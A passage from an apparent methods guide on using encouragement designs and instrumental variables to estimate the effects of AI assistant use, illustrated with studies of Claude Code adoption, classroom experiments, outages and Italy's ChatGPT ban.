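*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026), a study of Claude Code, uses several of these checks. It followed 5,346 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. By default, Claude Code names Claude as a co-author of each commit (a saved set of changes) it produces, so the researchers could date each developer's first visible use. They compared developers who had started using it with others who would start later. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. The average was below 1 because many developers made no public commits in a typical month.

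| Check | Estimated rise in languages used |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.53 |
| Adjusting for activity before adoption | 2.53 |
| Leaving out languages in the first Claude commit | 1.58 |
| Leaving out all commits co-authored by Claude | 1.66 |
| Pretending adoption happened 12 months earlier | 0.003 |

The last row suggests that the two groups were not already diverging a year before adoption. The other rows show that the rise does not come only from more active developers adopting first, or from counting Claude's own work.

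Quispe and Xu worry most that a new project might lead a developer both to install Claude Code and to use a new language, and none of the checks rules this out. For example, a developer may decide to build an app in Rust, which she doesn't know, and install Claude Code for that reason. She would have started using Rust that month anyway, perhaps with more difficulty. Moving the adoption date back a year can't detect this, because the project did not exist then. Leaving out Claude's commits doesn't help either, since a new project would also add languages to the code she writes herself.

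Activity began to rise in the month before adoption. The researchers attribute this partly to developers trying Claude Code before their first public commit with it, but they acknowledge that a new project could also explain it. They say a single project would not easily explain why the number of languages stayed higher for months, though a long project might. They describe their results as associations and say that a causal claim would require an outside change in access, such as a free version released in different regions at different times.

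The sample also includes only developers with at least five commits co-authored by Claude. Because this selects people by their behaviour after adoption, the estimate leaves out those who tried the tool once and gave up.

### Reweighting usage logs

AI companies publish data on what people use their assistants for. Economists use it to score how exposed each occupation is to AI, then examine whether employment has fallen in the more exposed ones. But an assistant's users are not a cross-section of the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but only 3.4% of American jobs. Food preparation workers account for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of jobs.

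Yin and Ogut reweighted the data so that each occupation counted in proportion to its share of employment. With Anthropic's data, reweighting shrank the estimated relationship between AI exposure and employment by 93%, and the estimate was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. With data from Microsoft Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce, the estimate shrank by 42% and remained statistically significant. Before reweighting, switching from Anthropic's consumer data to its business data reversed the sign of the estimate.

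Reweighting corrects for the mix of occupations, but not for who within each occupation chooses to use the assistant. To match the workforce, each conversation from a food preparation worker has to count about 13 times. Those conversations come from the few food preparation workers who use Claude, who may differ from the rest in their tasks, skills or ambitions. The logs contain no information about colleagues who never use Claude or people who have already lost their jobs. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the original and reweighted estimates as the ends of a range. The true value lies within that range only if selection within occupations biases the estimate in the same direction as selection between them, and no existing data can confirm that it does.

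## How does an encouragement design work?

Adjusting usage records can't remove unrecorded differences between people. An encouragement design avoids this problem by randomising something that changes how many people use an assistant, such as a reminder, a cash incentive or a training session. Everyone remains free to use the assistant or ignore it, so the design suits situations where researchers cannot deny people access. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) describes an experiment at a Chilean university whose rules did not allow him to withhold a study assistant from part of a class, but he could choose at random which students to email about it.

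### The steps

1. Randomly choose who gets the encouragement.
2. Leave the assistant open to both groups.
3. Record use and results for everyone, including people who ignored the encouragement and people who found the assistant by themselves.
4. Subtract the average result of the group without encouragement from the average result of the encouraged group. This is the intention-to-treat effect.
5. Divide it by the take-up difference to estimate the average effect of use among compliers.

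Researchers should decide in advance what counts as use, because the answer in step 5 depends on it.

### Why the division works

Let a, n and c be the shares of always-takers, never-takers and compliers in the population. Random assignment makes these shares the same in the encouraged and unencouraged groups, apart from chance differences.

Suppose the encouragement affects results only by getting people to use the assistant. Always-takers then have the same average result, A, whether or not they get the message, and never-takers have the same average, N. Compliers average C₁ if they get the message, because they use the assistant, and C₀ if they don't. The overall averages are:

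Encouraged: a × A + n × N + c × C₁

Not encouraged: a × A + n × N + c × C₀

The first two terms cancel when we subtract, which leaves an intention-to-treat effect of c × (C₁ − C₀). The share of people using the assistant is a + c in the encouraged group and a in the other, so the difference in take-up is c. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by this difference gives C₁ − C₀, the average effect of use among compliers.

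The algebra also requires that nobody react to encouragement by refusing an assistant they would otherwise have used. The assistant can help some people more than others, because Imbens and Angrist (1994) proved their result without assuming equal effects.

In the invented population, the two halves would score 70 and 60 without the assistant, and using it adds 1 point. To illustrate the method, suppose an email raises use by 20 percentage points in both halves, from 80% to 100% among motivated people and from 20% to 40% among the others.

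| Group | Share of people | Average score with the email | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 50% | 69 | 69 |
| Never-takers | 30% | 60 | 60 |
| Compliers | 20% | 66 | 65 |
| Everyone | 100% | 65.7 | 65.5 |

The email raises the average score by 0.2 points and the share of people who use the assistant by 0.2. Dividing the first increase by the second gives 1 point, the true effect. The analyst doesn't need to know who is motivated, or even who the compliers are. In the encouraged group, compliers can't be told apart from always-takers, since both use the assistant.

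Comparing users with non-users would be even more misleading after the email than before it. Within the encouraged group, users average 68.1 and non-users 60. The gap has grown from 7 points to 8.1 because every motivated person is now a user, not because the assistant works any better.

### Earlier uses

Around 1970, evaluators of *Sesame Street*, an American educational television programme, encouraged randomly chosen families to watch it, because they couldn't stop other families from watching. Doctors face a similar problem with treatments that they already recommend. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) describes a flu vaccine experiment that McDonald, Hiu and Tierney published in 1992. To find out whether vaccination reduced flu-related hospital visits, they sent letters to randomly chosen physicians, reminding them that flu season was coming and encouraging them to vaccinate their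 patients. They did not assign anyone to be vaccinated or to go without. The statistician Marvin Zelen had written about such "encouragement designs" since 1979.

Economists had been dividing one effect by another for much longer. Imbens illustrates the older approach with data from the Fulton fish market in New York. Storms at sea make fish harder to catch but should not change how much fish people want at a given price. On a logarithmic scale, the price of whiting was 0.34 higher on stormy days and the quantity sold was 0.36 lower. Dividing the second number by the first gives an estimate that a 1% increase in price reduced the amount people bought by about 1.1%. The storm corresponds to the email, and the price to use of the assistant.

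*Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993) combined instrumental variables, a method from economics, with the potential outcomes framework from statistics. The paper appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1996, and researchers still follow it in using the term "compliers".

### An econometrics course in Chile

Gallegos built a version of ChatGPT for an undergraduate econometrics course at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, using lecture notes, problem sets and exams from ten earlier semesters. He then ran two experiments with it across the course's seven sections in the second half of 2025.

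The first tested whether encouraging students to use the assistant would improve their midterm grades. One third of the students got three emails that introduced the assistant, gave an example of how to revise with it, and linked to a short video. The other students could find the assistant on the course website. Emailing only a third of the class limited how many students could pass the information on to classmates. The analysis covers 303 students, about 80% of those enrolled.

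Two thirds of the students who got no emails knew about the assistant anyway, and half had used it. The emails raised awareness by 21 percentage points and use by 11. Midterm grades rose by 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.12. One standard deviation, a measure of how widely grades vary, was about 18.5 points out of 100 on this exam. The estimated gain was therefore about 1 point, and the true effect could easily have been zero.

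Gallegos divided the effect on grades (0.053) by the rise in awareness (0.213), which gives about 0.25 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.54. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to +1.3, so learning about the assistant could have greatly lowered or greatly raised the grades of the students whom the emails informed.

This estimate describes the effect of knowing about the assistant, but some students who knew about it didn't use it. To estimate the effect of using it, we would divide the small difference in grades by 0.112 instead, which gives about 0.47 with a standard error of about 1. Dividing by a smaller number increases the estimate and its standard error in the same proportion. Gallegos reports that his conclusions were the same when he analysed use instead of awareness.

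The figures for use also rely on students' memories. The assistant did not log who used it, so Gallegos stapled a short survey to the exam. Students who had just received three emails about the assistant may have been more likely to remember or claim that they had tried it. If so, the true rise in use was below 11 points, and the effect of use per student would be larger than the result of the division.

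The second experiment took place before the final exam. Gallegos randomised the class again, this time into halves, and emailed one half three times with advice on using the assistant. The advice was to treat it as a tutor, ask for step-by-step reasoning, have it write practice questions, and check its answers.

| | Emails encouraging use | Emails on how to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | Midterm | Final |
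| Students with and without the emails | 101 and 202 | 140 and 149 |
| Had used the assistant, without the emails | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Rise in the share who had used it | 11.2 points | 10.9 points |
| Rise in the share who knew about it, or who had seen the advice | 21.3 points | 58.3 points |
| Change in grades, in standard deviations (standard error) | +0.05 (0.12) | +0.22 (0.10) |
| Effect of knowing about it, or of seeing the advice (standard error) | +0.25 (0.54) | +0.39 (0.18) |

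The advice raised final grades by 0.22 standard deviations and increased the share of students who passed the exam from about 65% to 77%. The business students' exam had a multiple-choice part and a part that required written reasoning, and almost all of their gain came from the written part.

Dividing 0.22 by the 11-point rise in use would imply that using the assistant raised a student's grade by 2 standard deviations, or about 32 points out of 100. More plausibly, the advice also helped students who would have used the assistant anyway. They may have applied it to other AI tools too, since 95% of the students who didn't get the emails used at least one for studying. Gallegos therefore divided by the rise in the share of students who had seen the advice, and he describes the result as the effect of all the guidance together. Some of it, such as doing more practice questions, could help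 a student who never opened the assistant.

Gallegos concludes that learning depends more on how students use the assistant than on whether they adopt it. The second experiment supports fairly well the claim that how students use it matters, but the evidence that this matters more than adoption is weaker. The difference between the two effects on grades is about 0.17 standard deviations, with a standard error of roughly 0.15 if we treat the estimates as independent, so it could be due to chance. The exams also differed in that students had more reason to study for the final, since they needed to pass the course to enter the next stage of their degree. Gallegos acknowledges that a larger sample might have detected a small effect at the midterm.

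### How many people does it take?

The Chilean midterm experiment could not have reliably detected a realistic effect of using the assistant. Its standard error was 0.116 standard deviations, and an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.32 standard deviations here. The emails persuaded about one student in nine to use the assistant, so for the average grade to rise that much, use would have had to raise those students' grades by about 2.9 standard deviations.

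A standard formula gives the number of people an experiment needs. It assumes that researchers split participants equally between two groups, use the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists:

people needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (effect of the encouragement)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. The effect is measured in standard deviations. If everyone in one group uses the assistant and nobody in the other does, detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 31.4 / 0.04, or about 780 people. With partial compliance, the effect of the encouragement is only 0.2 times the difference in take-up. The formula divides by the square of that smaller number, so the study needs more people.

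| Take-up difference | Effect of the encouragement, in standard deviations | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 0.2 | 780 |
| 50 points | 0.1 | 3,100 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 19,600 |
| 11.2 points | 0.022 | 62,500 |
| 5 points | 0.01 | 314,000 |

With the take-up difference in Chile, researchers would need about 80 times as many people as with full compliance, because 89% of participants would behave the same way with or without the emails. Variation in these participants' grades adds noise to both averages, but they contribute nothing to the difference. Researchers can't leave them out because they can't identify them.

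A better encouragement can therefore help more than a bigger sample. If a cash reward doubled the take-up difference from 11.2 to 22.4 percentage points, the experiment would need about 15,600 people instead of 62,500. But a reward may attract different compliers than an email would, and a large enough one might affect results directly. Researchers can also pick a population where few people use the assistant yet. In Chile, half of the students used it without encouragement, so the emails could have changed the behaviour of at most the other half.

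If last year's grades explain half the variation in this year's, adjusting for them also roughly halves the number of people needed. The Chilean case would still require more than 30,000 people, far more than take econometrics at most universities.

### Assigned practice before class

Teachers can assign AI use as well as invite it. In *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2026) built AI practice into a course at Columbia Business School. For each of 759 MBA students, they randomly chose two of ten class sessions to prepare for with a voice assistant. The student took a position on a question about that day's business case, and the assistant argued the opposite. Students could not use the assistant for the other eight sessions.

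Every student got the assistant, and the researchers randomised only when each student got it. This makes the experiment stricter than a pure encouragement design, but the effect of assignment on the outcome is still divided by its effect on use, because assigned students could ignore the assistant or hold only a brief conversation. At least 92% of assigned students submitted a conversation in each session. The researchers counted a conversation as use only if it lasted ten minutes, and by that measure assignment raised use by 49 percentage points the first time and 53 the second.

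Teaching assistants who did not know the assignments recorded how often students spoke up voluntarily. The AI assistant had no detectable effect on participation in the class that students had prepared for. But after the second assignment, students made 0.112 more contributions per session for the rest of the course (standard error 0.046). The estimated effect of actually using the AI assistant for the second time was 0.227 contributions per session (standard error 0.096), or 31% of the average of 0.73.

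When assignment raises take-up by about 50 percentage points, the effect of use is about twice the effect of assignment. In Chile, the effect of use was nine times the effect of assignment. The statistical evidence for the larger figure is no stronger, because both estimates are about 2.4 times their standard errors.

The 31% is only the additional effect of the second use. The estimated effect of the first use was −0.059 contributions, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Together, the two effects come to 0.168 contributions, or 23% of the average. Wang and colleagues tested several time periods and did not adjust for the number of tests, so the benefit of a second use is no more than promising until someone repeats the experiment.

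The estimated effect of use also depends heavily on how use is defined. When Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold from ten minutes to four, assignment raised use by as much as 92 points, and the estimated effect of the second use fell from 0.227 to 0.122. Students' behaviour and the effect of assignment were the same under both definitions, but the estimate fell because the effect of assignment was divided by a larger increase in use.

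The right threshold depends on whether short conversations help. If a six-minute conversation does some good, the ten-minute definition makes the effect of use look too large, because it counts a student who had one as a non-user and attributes her improvement to users. Wang and colleagues list short conversations, email reminders and changes in how students prepared as ways their assumptions could fail. If they had chosen the definition after seeing the results, they could have nearly doubled the headline effect without changing any data. They reported the results for all the thresholds, so readers can see the range.

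### An encouragement that changed no behaviour

Some encouragements fail altogether. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, economists Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations between November 2023 and January 2024. The survey included an experiment in which workers estimated whether ChatGPT could halve the time they spent on each of six tasks in their job. A randomly chosen group of about 6,000 then saw experts' assessments of the same tasks, with short explanations, while a similar number saw only a summary of their own answers.

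Seeing the experts' assessments closed about 15% of the gap between those assessments and workers' own estimates. More than half of this change remained two weeks later, when around 4,000 workers answered a follow-up survey. But seeing the assessments had no detectable effect on how much workers had used ChatGPT in the meantime. Workers in the control group had used it for about 8% of the tasks.

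Humlum and Vestergaard wanted to find out whether workers' beliefs were holding back adoption, and their experiment let them do so. But the same information can't be used to measure ChatGPT's effect on wages or productivity, because it produced no increase in use to divide by. Even an increase of half a percentage point would mean dividing by 0.005, which would multiply any chance difference in wages by 200.

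Workers' survey answers may explain why the information didn't work. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers why they did not plan to use ChatGPT for tasks where they thought it could halve their time, the most common answers were that they needed training (42%) and that their employer restricted its use (36%). Knowing more about the benefits removes neither obstacle. A training course might remove the first, and an employer might remove the second by lifting the restriction for randomly chosen teams.

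Accurate information, when used as an encouragement, can also push people in opposite directions. A worker who underestimated ChatGPT may become keener to try it, while one who expected too much may lose interest. Some workers would then use it less because of the encouragement, which breaks one of the assumptions behind the division.

A small pilot can reveal most of these problems. Researchers need far fewer people to test whether an email changes use than to test whether use changes exam results. If the email raised use from 50% to 61%, they could detect the change with roughly 650 people, about 1% of the number needed to detect the effect on exam results.

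### A programming course where the offer lowered participation

An invitation can also affect people who never accept it. In *The GPT Surprise*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues report a 2023 experiment in Code in Place, a free online programming course run by Stanford University. They randomly gave 3,581 of 5,831 active students access to GPT-4 through a chat page on the course website and told them about it by email. The other 2,250 got neither, although they could have used ChatGPT elsewhere. Nine days later, the course invited everyone to take an optional exam.

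Only 14.2% of the students with access used GPT-4 before the exam. Yet exam participation was 4.3 percentage points lower in the offered group than in the control group (44.1% versus 48.4%), with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 6.9 points. Homework completion in the last week was lower by a similar amount, though the two groups had completed homework at similar rates before the email.

Comparing users with non-users would have suggested the opposite. Among students offered GPT-4, 62.4% of those who used it took the exam, compared with 41.1% of those who did not. The users had attended more of the course's teaching sessions before the experiment began.

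Dividing the fall in participation by the take-up difference gives −4.3 / 0.142, or about −30 points. Since 62% of GPT-4 users took the exam, an effect that large would mean that about 93% of them would have taken it without GPT-4, in a course where fewer than half of students did. The email more likely discouraged some students who never opened the chat page. Nie and colleagues suggest that it may have made students worry about whether programming jobs would still exist. Nearly half had joined the course hoping for such a job, and participation fell most among students aged 23 to 40 and those with some coding experience. The experiment did not test this explanation.

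Nie and colleagues did use the division for exam scores. Among students who took the exam, those in the offered group scored 0.9 points higher out of 100, and the estimated effect on GPT-4 users was 4.5 points. When they filled in the missing scores with a statistical model, the estimate for users rose to 6.9 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.1. Neither estimate was statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of statistical tests they ran.

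The missing scores make even this cautious result hard to interpret. More than half of the students did not take the exam, and the offer affected who did. Lee's trimming method, described earlier, would remove about 9% of the control group's scores to make the groups comparable. Removing the lowest 9% would probably raise the control average enough to cancel the 0.9-point advantage. The method also assumes that the offer did not make some students more likely to take the exam and others less likely, which may be false here. Among 180 students from the least developed countries, 42.3% of the offered group took the exam, compared with 27.5% of the control group, though this difference could be due to chance.

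## When does an instrument mislead?

Dividing the effect of an encouragement by the difference in take-up gives the effect of use only if five assumptions hold. In the Stanford programming course, one assumption probably failed, because the email about GPT-4 seems to have discouraged students who never opened the chatbot. Randomisation guarantees only the independence assumption, and many researchers use instruments that nobody randomised.

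### Relevance

The instrument has to measurably change how many people use the assistant. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), randomly assigned access to ChatGPT raised the share of students who used it by 65.9 percentage points, from almost zero. The estimated effect of use is the difference in outcomes divided by this difference in use, so a chance shift of 2 points in the difference in use would change the estimate by about 3%. If the true difference in use were 4 points, the same shift could double the estimate or cut it by a third.

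A weak instrument also pulls the estimate towards the biased comparison of users with non-users. Random assignment can, by chance, put a few more motivated people in the encouraged group, which then has more users and higher marks. If the encouragement adds hardly any users, this imbalance accounts for most of the difference between the groups in both use and marks. The estimate, which divides the difference in marks by the difference in use, then reflects the effect of motivation.

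Economists measure an instrument's strength with the F statistic, which compares the change in use with what chance alone would produce. Many treat a value below 10 as a warning. With several instruments, roughly 1/F of the naive bias remains. The naive comparison in the invented population was wrong by 6 points, so an F of 10 would leave about 0.6 points of bias, and an F of 2 would leave about 3. With a single instrument, estimates are usually less biased on average, but individual estimates can be very wrong.

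*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) used ChatGPT outages as instruments in two programming courses with 113 students at a Dutch university. The study compared each homework answer with 50 ChatGPT solutions and treated similarity as a sign of use. Without instruments, code identical to a ChatGPT solution was associated with a grade 0.18 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. With instruments, the estimate was −0.35 (standard error 0.56). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to +0.7, so it includes effects below −1, which are impossible on this scale. The F statistics for the two first-stage regressions were 13.9 and 5.6.

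### Independence

An instrument can mislead if the people it reaches already differ from the others in ways that affect the outcome. Assigning people by coin toss prevents this, but outages don't reach students at random. A student who spends three hours on a question is more likely to run into an outage than one who finishes in ten minutes, and she is probably finding the course harder. Lehmann and colleagues adjusted for the time each student took, which solves the problem only if their equation correctly describes how time relates to grades.

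Outages may also cluster at unusual times. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) presents a registry of AI outages from 2025 and 2026. Of the model disruptions that companies explained, they attributed 19% to overload and 27% to cloud provider failures. Overload outages happen when unusually many people are busy, so comparing those hours with quiet ones brings back activity bias. Researchers can't simply exclude these outages, because companies give no cause in 95% of status reports.

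Researchers can check whether the groups had similar characteristics and results beforehand, though hidden differences may remain.

### Exclusion

The instrument must affect results only through use of the assistant. A reminder to use a study assistant is also a reminder to study, and some students will respond by opening a textbook. If everyone responds to such a reminder in the same way, then:

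estimate = true effect + (direct effect of the reminder ÷ take-up difference)

Suppose the assistant has no effect on grades, but the reminder itself raises grades by 0.02 standard deviations and use by 10 percentage points. Dividing the change in grades by the change in use gives an estimated effect of 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2 standard deviations, which is respectable for an educational programme. With a take-up difference of 66 points, the same direct effect would add only 0.03 to the estimate.

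A better design can make exclusion more plausible. Researchers could send the control group an equally cheerful reminder to study that doesn't mention the assistant. They can also check whether the instrument has an effect on people whose use it could not have changed, such as students without access to the assistant.

In the Alibaba experiment, *Generative AI in Action* used randomly assigned access to the assistant as an instrument for agents' usage rate. The exclusion restriction would fail if agents learned from suggestions that the researchers did not count as use.

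Exclusion matters most when the take-up difference is small. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households. Their instrument was the share of a household's browsing time in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, spent on sites whose functions ChatGPT can perform. Households one standard deviation higher on this measure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. They estimated that adopting ChatGPT raised leisure browsing by 150 log points, a factor of about 4.5.

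Multiplying the estimated effect per adopter (1.5) by the difference in take-up (0.025) gives about 0.04, so the result depends on a difference of about 4% in the growth of leisure browsing between households one standard deviation apart. Other things could easily cause a difference that small. For example, a household that spent 2021 looking for work online may have found a job and had less need for those sites. Blank and colleagues controlled for demographics and the broad mix of browsing, which should remove some of this problem. Their data also omit phones. If the instrument also predicts adoption by people who used ChatGPT only on their phones, the true difference in take-up was larger and the effect per adopter smaller.

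### Monotonicity

An instrument can mislead if the encouragement makes some people use the assistant less. Statisticians call these people defiers. For example, a student who gets a third email about the university's assistant might start to suspect that her teachers are reading her questions, and stop using it.

Suppose an email persuades 15% of students to use the assistant, which raises their marks by 1 point each. The email also discourages another 5% from using it, and they each score 3 points lower without it. The average change in marks is 0.15 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0. Take-up rises by 10 percentage points, so the estimated effect is zero, even though using the assistant raises marks for everyone whose behaviour the email changed.

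Chen and colleagues, who studied the consent procedures in a cancer-screening trial, point out that researchers cannot verify monotonicity from data, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the encouragement. Researchers can still compare take-up within subgroups. If the email lowers use among older students, the assumption is false, but a rise in every subgroup doesn't prove it true. If the control group has no access to the assistant, monotonicity holds because an offer can't reduce use below zero.

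### No spillovers

Encouraging one person to use an assistant must not change another person's use or results. Nobody supervised the homework in the Dutch courses, so a student could copy a classmate's ChatGPT-written answer and benefit from ChatGPT without opening it.

Suppose using an assistant raises homework marks by 10 points, and an email encouraging students to use it raises use by 20 percentage points. The students who got the email should then average 2 points more than those who didn't, and dividing 2 by 0.2 gives the true effect of 10 points. If the students without the email copy from those who got it, and this raises their average by 1 point, the difference falls to 1 point and the estimate falls to 5.

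Lehmann and colleagues adjusted for similarity between students' answers. Researchers who can choose who gets the encouragement can do better by randomising whole classes or offices, or by encouraging a larger share of some classes than of others and checking whether use or marks change among the students who weren't encouraged.

### Who are the compliers?

Even a perfect instrument estimates the effect only for compliers, the people whose use of the assistant it changes, and the study design determines who they are. When everyone already has access, enthusiasts use the assistant without being reminded, and determined refusers ignore the reminder. The compliers are the lukewarm users in between, who may benefit less than enthusiasts. When the control group has no access, enthusiasts become compliers too. In the experiment that raised use by 65.9 points, the best predictor of taking up the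 offer was already using AI often for academic work.

Recruitment narrows the group further. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment that paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI for one day or two weeks. Only people willing to do so for $40 a week could join, so the result may not apply to anyone who would have demanded $200.

Researchers can describe the compliers as a group. The share of compliers with some trait, recorded before the experiment, is:

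share of everyone with the trait × (take-up difference among people with it ÷ overall take-up difference)

Suppose half the students are first-years, and an email raises use by 15 percentage points among them and 5 among the rest. The email then raises use by 10 points overall, and first-years make up 0.5 × 15 / 10 = 75% of compliers.

Using encouragements of two strengths can show whether more reluctant people respond differently. In the screening trial, Chen and colleagues estimated that screening changed the rate of colorectal cancer by −0.6 percentage points among people who would comply under either consent procedure (95% confidence interval −1.9 to +0.7). Among those who would comply only under the later procedure, the estimate was +1.5 points (−2.0 to +4.9). Neither estimate differs clearly from zero. The second interval is much wider partly because that group was about half as large.

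Researchers can use an experiment to bound the average effect on everyone, including people whose behaviour it didn't change. They can't observe never-takers' results with the assistant or always-takers' results without it, but on a pass-or-fail exam those missing pass rates must lie between 0% and 100%. The possible average effects therefore span 100 percentage points minus the difference in take-up. If take-up differs by 11 points, the range is 89 points wide, which is nearly useless.

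Bounds on the average effect are informative when almost everyone complies. Suppose an offer raises use of the assistant from zero to 90% and raises compliers' pass rate by 20 points. The other 10% are never-takers, and 70% of them pass without the assistant, so using it could lower their pass rate by at most 70 points or raise it by at most 30. The average effect on everyone then lies between 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 70 = 11 points and 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21 points.

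### The consumer-complaints instrument

Shin and colleagues, whose study suggested that people less likely to win relief turned to language models more, had no experiment. As instruments, they used two measures of each complainant's zip code area from a 2017–2021 survey: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who spoke a language other than English at home. Language models are easier to use with internet access and more useful to people who face language barriers. Shin and colleagues estimated that using a language model raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

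They argue that the exclusion restriction holds because companies' complaint handlers focus on the text and would be unlikely to look up an area's internet access. They also adjusted for local income and education and for the subject and content of each complaint. As a check, they examined 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT's release, when the instruments could not have affected relief through its use, and found that neither instrument predicted relief.

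However, this check could easily have missed a problem, because the instruments barely change use. According to the study's estimates, moving from an area where nobody speaks another language at home to one where everyone does raises the odds of using a language model by about 35%. If a tenth of complaints involve one, that is an increase of about 3 percentage points, which would raise the odds of relief by only about 1%. Yet the results from before ChatGPT are compatible with a direct effect anywhere from 5% lower odds of relief to 6% higher. Such an effect could arise because people in different areas may deal with different banks, for example, and the main analysis does not control for the company.

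The interval of 4.9 to 8.9 is also surprisingly narrow. With instruments this weak, a conventional estimate would have a standard error of tens of percentage points, even with 244,407 complaints, but the study's is about 1 point. The precision probably comes from the statistical model, which predicts each person's chance of using a language model and treats the prediction error as a measure of hidden traits. Those predictions also vary by month, state and type of complaint, so the result can depend heavily on whether the model's equations have the right form. Shin and colleagues tried several versions and found a positive effect each time.

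Shin and colleagues' three online experiments provide better evidence that language models help. Participants read complaints, either in the original or as edited by ChatGPT, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation. Editing raised the ratings by 0.17 to 0.32 points. Better writing therefore plausibly helps complainants, but the figure of 6.9 points depends on an exclusion assumption that the data can't adequately test. As they acknowledge, language models may also prompt complaints from people who otherwise wouldn't have complained, which would change the mix of cases.

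### Chatbot outages

An outage takes an assistant away from everyone at once, whatever their motivation. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) uses ChatGPT outages to study the stock market and concludes that many investors use ChatGPT in ways that affect their trading. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) estimates that small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages. The analysis passed a placebo test and checks that excluded short outages, days with company news and days with major economic announcements.

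Trading records don't show who was using ChatGPT, so a study that uses ChatGPT outages as an instrument with only these records can't divide the change in trading by the change in ChatGPT use. It can estimate the effect of an outage on the market but not the effect of ChatGPT on an investor who uses it. The exclusion restriction would fail if the cloud failure that stopped ChatGPT also slowed a broker's website, because that could affect trading directly.

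Wu tested for this kind of problem by comparing outcomes that an AI outage should affect with others that it should not. The study covers operators of automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%). The number releasing any new program (most were unrelated to trading) was 94% of its usual level (84% to 105%), and arbitrage by programs already running did not slow. This pattern suggests that operators released fewer trading programs because they had lost access to their coding assistants, since a general internet failure would have disrupted the other activities too.

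In one comparison, liquidations unexpectedly ran at between a quarter and a half of their usual rate during outages. Programs carry out liquidations by seizing the collateral of borrowers whose loans have become too risky, and programs that were already running should not have needed a coding assistant. Liquidations come in bursts when prices move, so the outages may have coincided with calm markets, but Wu could not establish the reason.

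Even a clean outage study measures the effect of briefly losing an assistant, which may differ from the effect of having one. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-service agents who, after several months with an assistant, kept working faster even during outages. They had presumably learned from it, and an outage doesn't remove what they learned.

### Bans and regional releases

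A national ban lasts longer than an outage, but people may bypass it. Using a text classifier, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, found more signs of ChatGPT use in scientific preprints from countries where it was unavailable, chiefly China, than in those from countries with legal access. An analyst who used legal access as an instrument in this setting would divide by a take-up difference with the wrong sign.

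Studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban, which lasted from the end of March to 28 April 2023, have produced conflicting results. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about 50% in the first two working days. A later version with more than 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), reached a different conclusion, as did *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), which followed 88,022 users.

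| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, later version | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before and after the ban began | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban, four weeks after |
| Overall or experienced users | No systematic effect on experienced users' overall output | Output down 6.4% overall |
| Less experienced users | About 10% more likely to produce anything in the first two working days | Output down 15.2% |

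The two studies may disagree because a beginner who loses ChatGPT could be busier for two days but less productive over a month. They also define output and experience differently. Neither study had data on who had been using ChatGPT or who stopped, so neither can measure the difference in take-up.

Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians turned to tools for hiding their location. Bonabi and colleagues got similar results when they used only the first week of the ban, before such tools had much time to spread. They also checked whether programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot. Output fell by 5.2% in projects that used only languages Copilot fully supported, and by 8.5% in projects that used only other languages. They saw no evidence of switching, but switching would produce a smaller fall where Copilot worked well. The difference is too imprecise to show whether programmers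 switched.

Independence is also doubtful because only one country had a ban. Anything else that affected Italian programmers that April would look like an effect of the ban, and studying more programmers would not separate the two. Relative to the comparison countries, Italian output was about 6% higher seven and eight weeks before the ban than in the week before it. That difference could be chance, but it is as large as the estimated effect.

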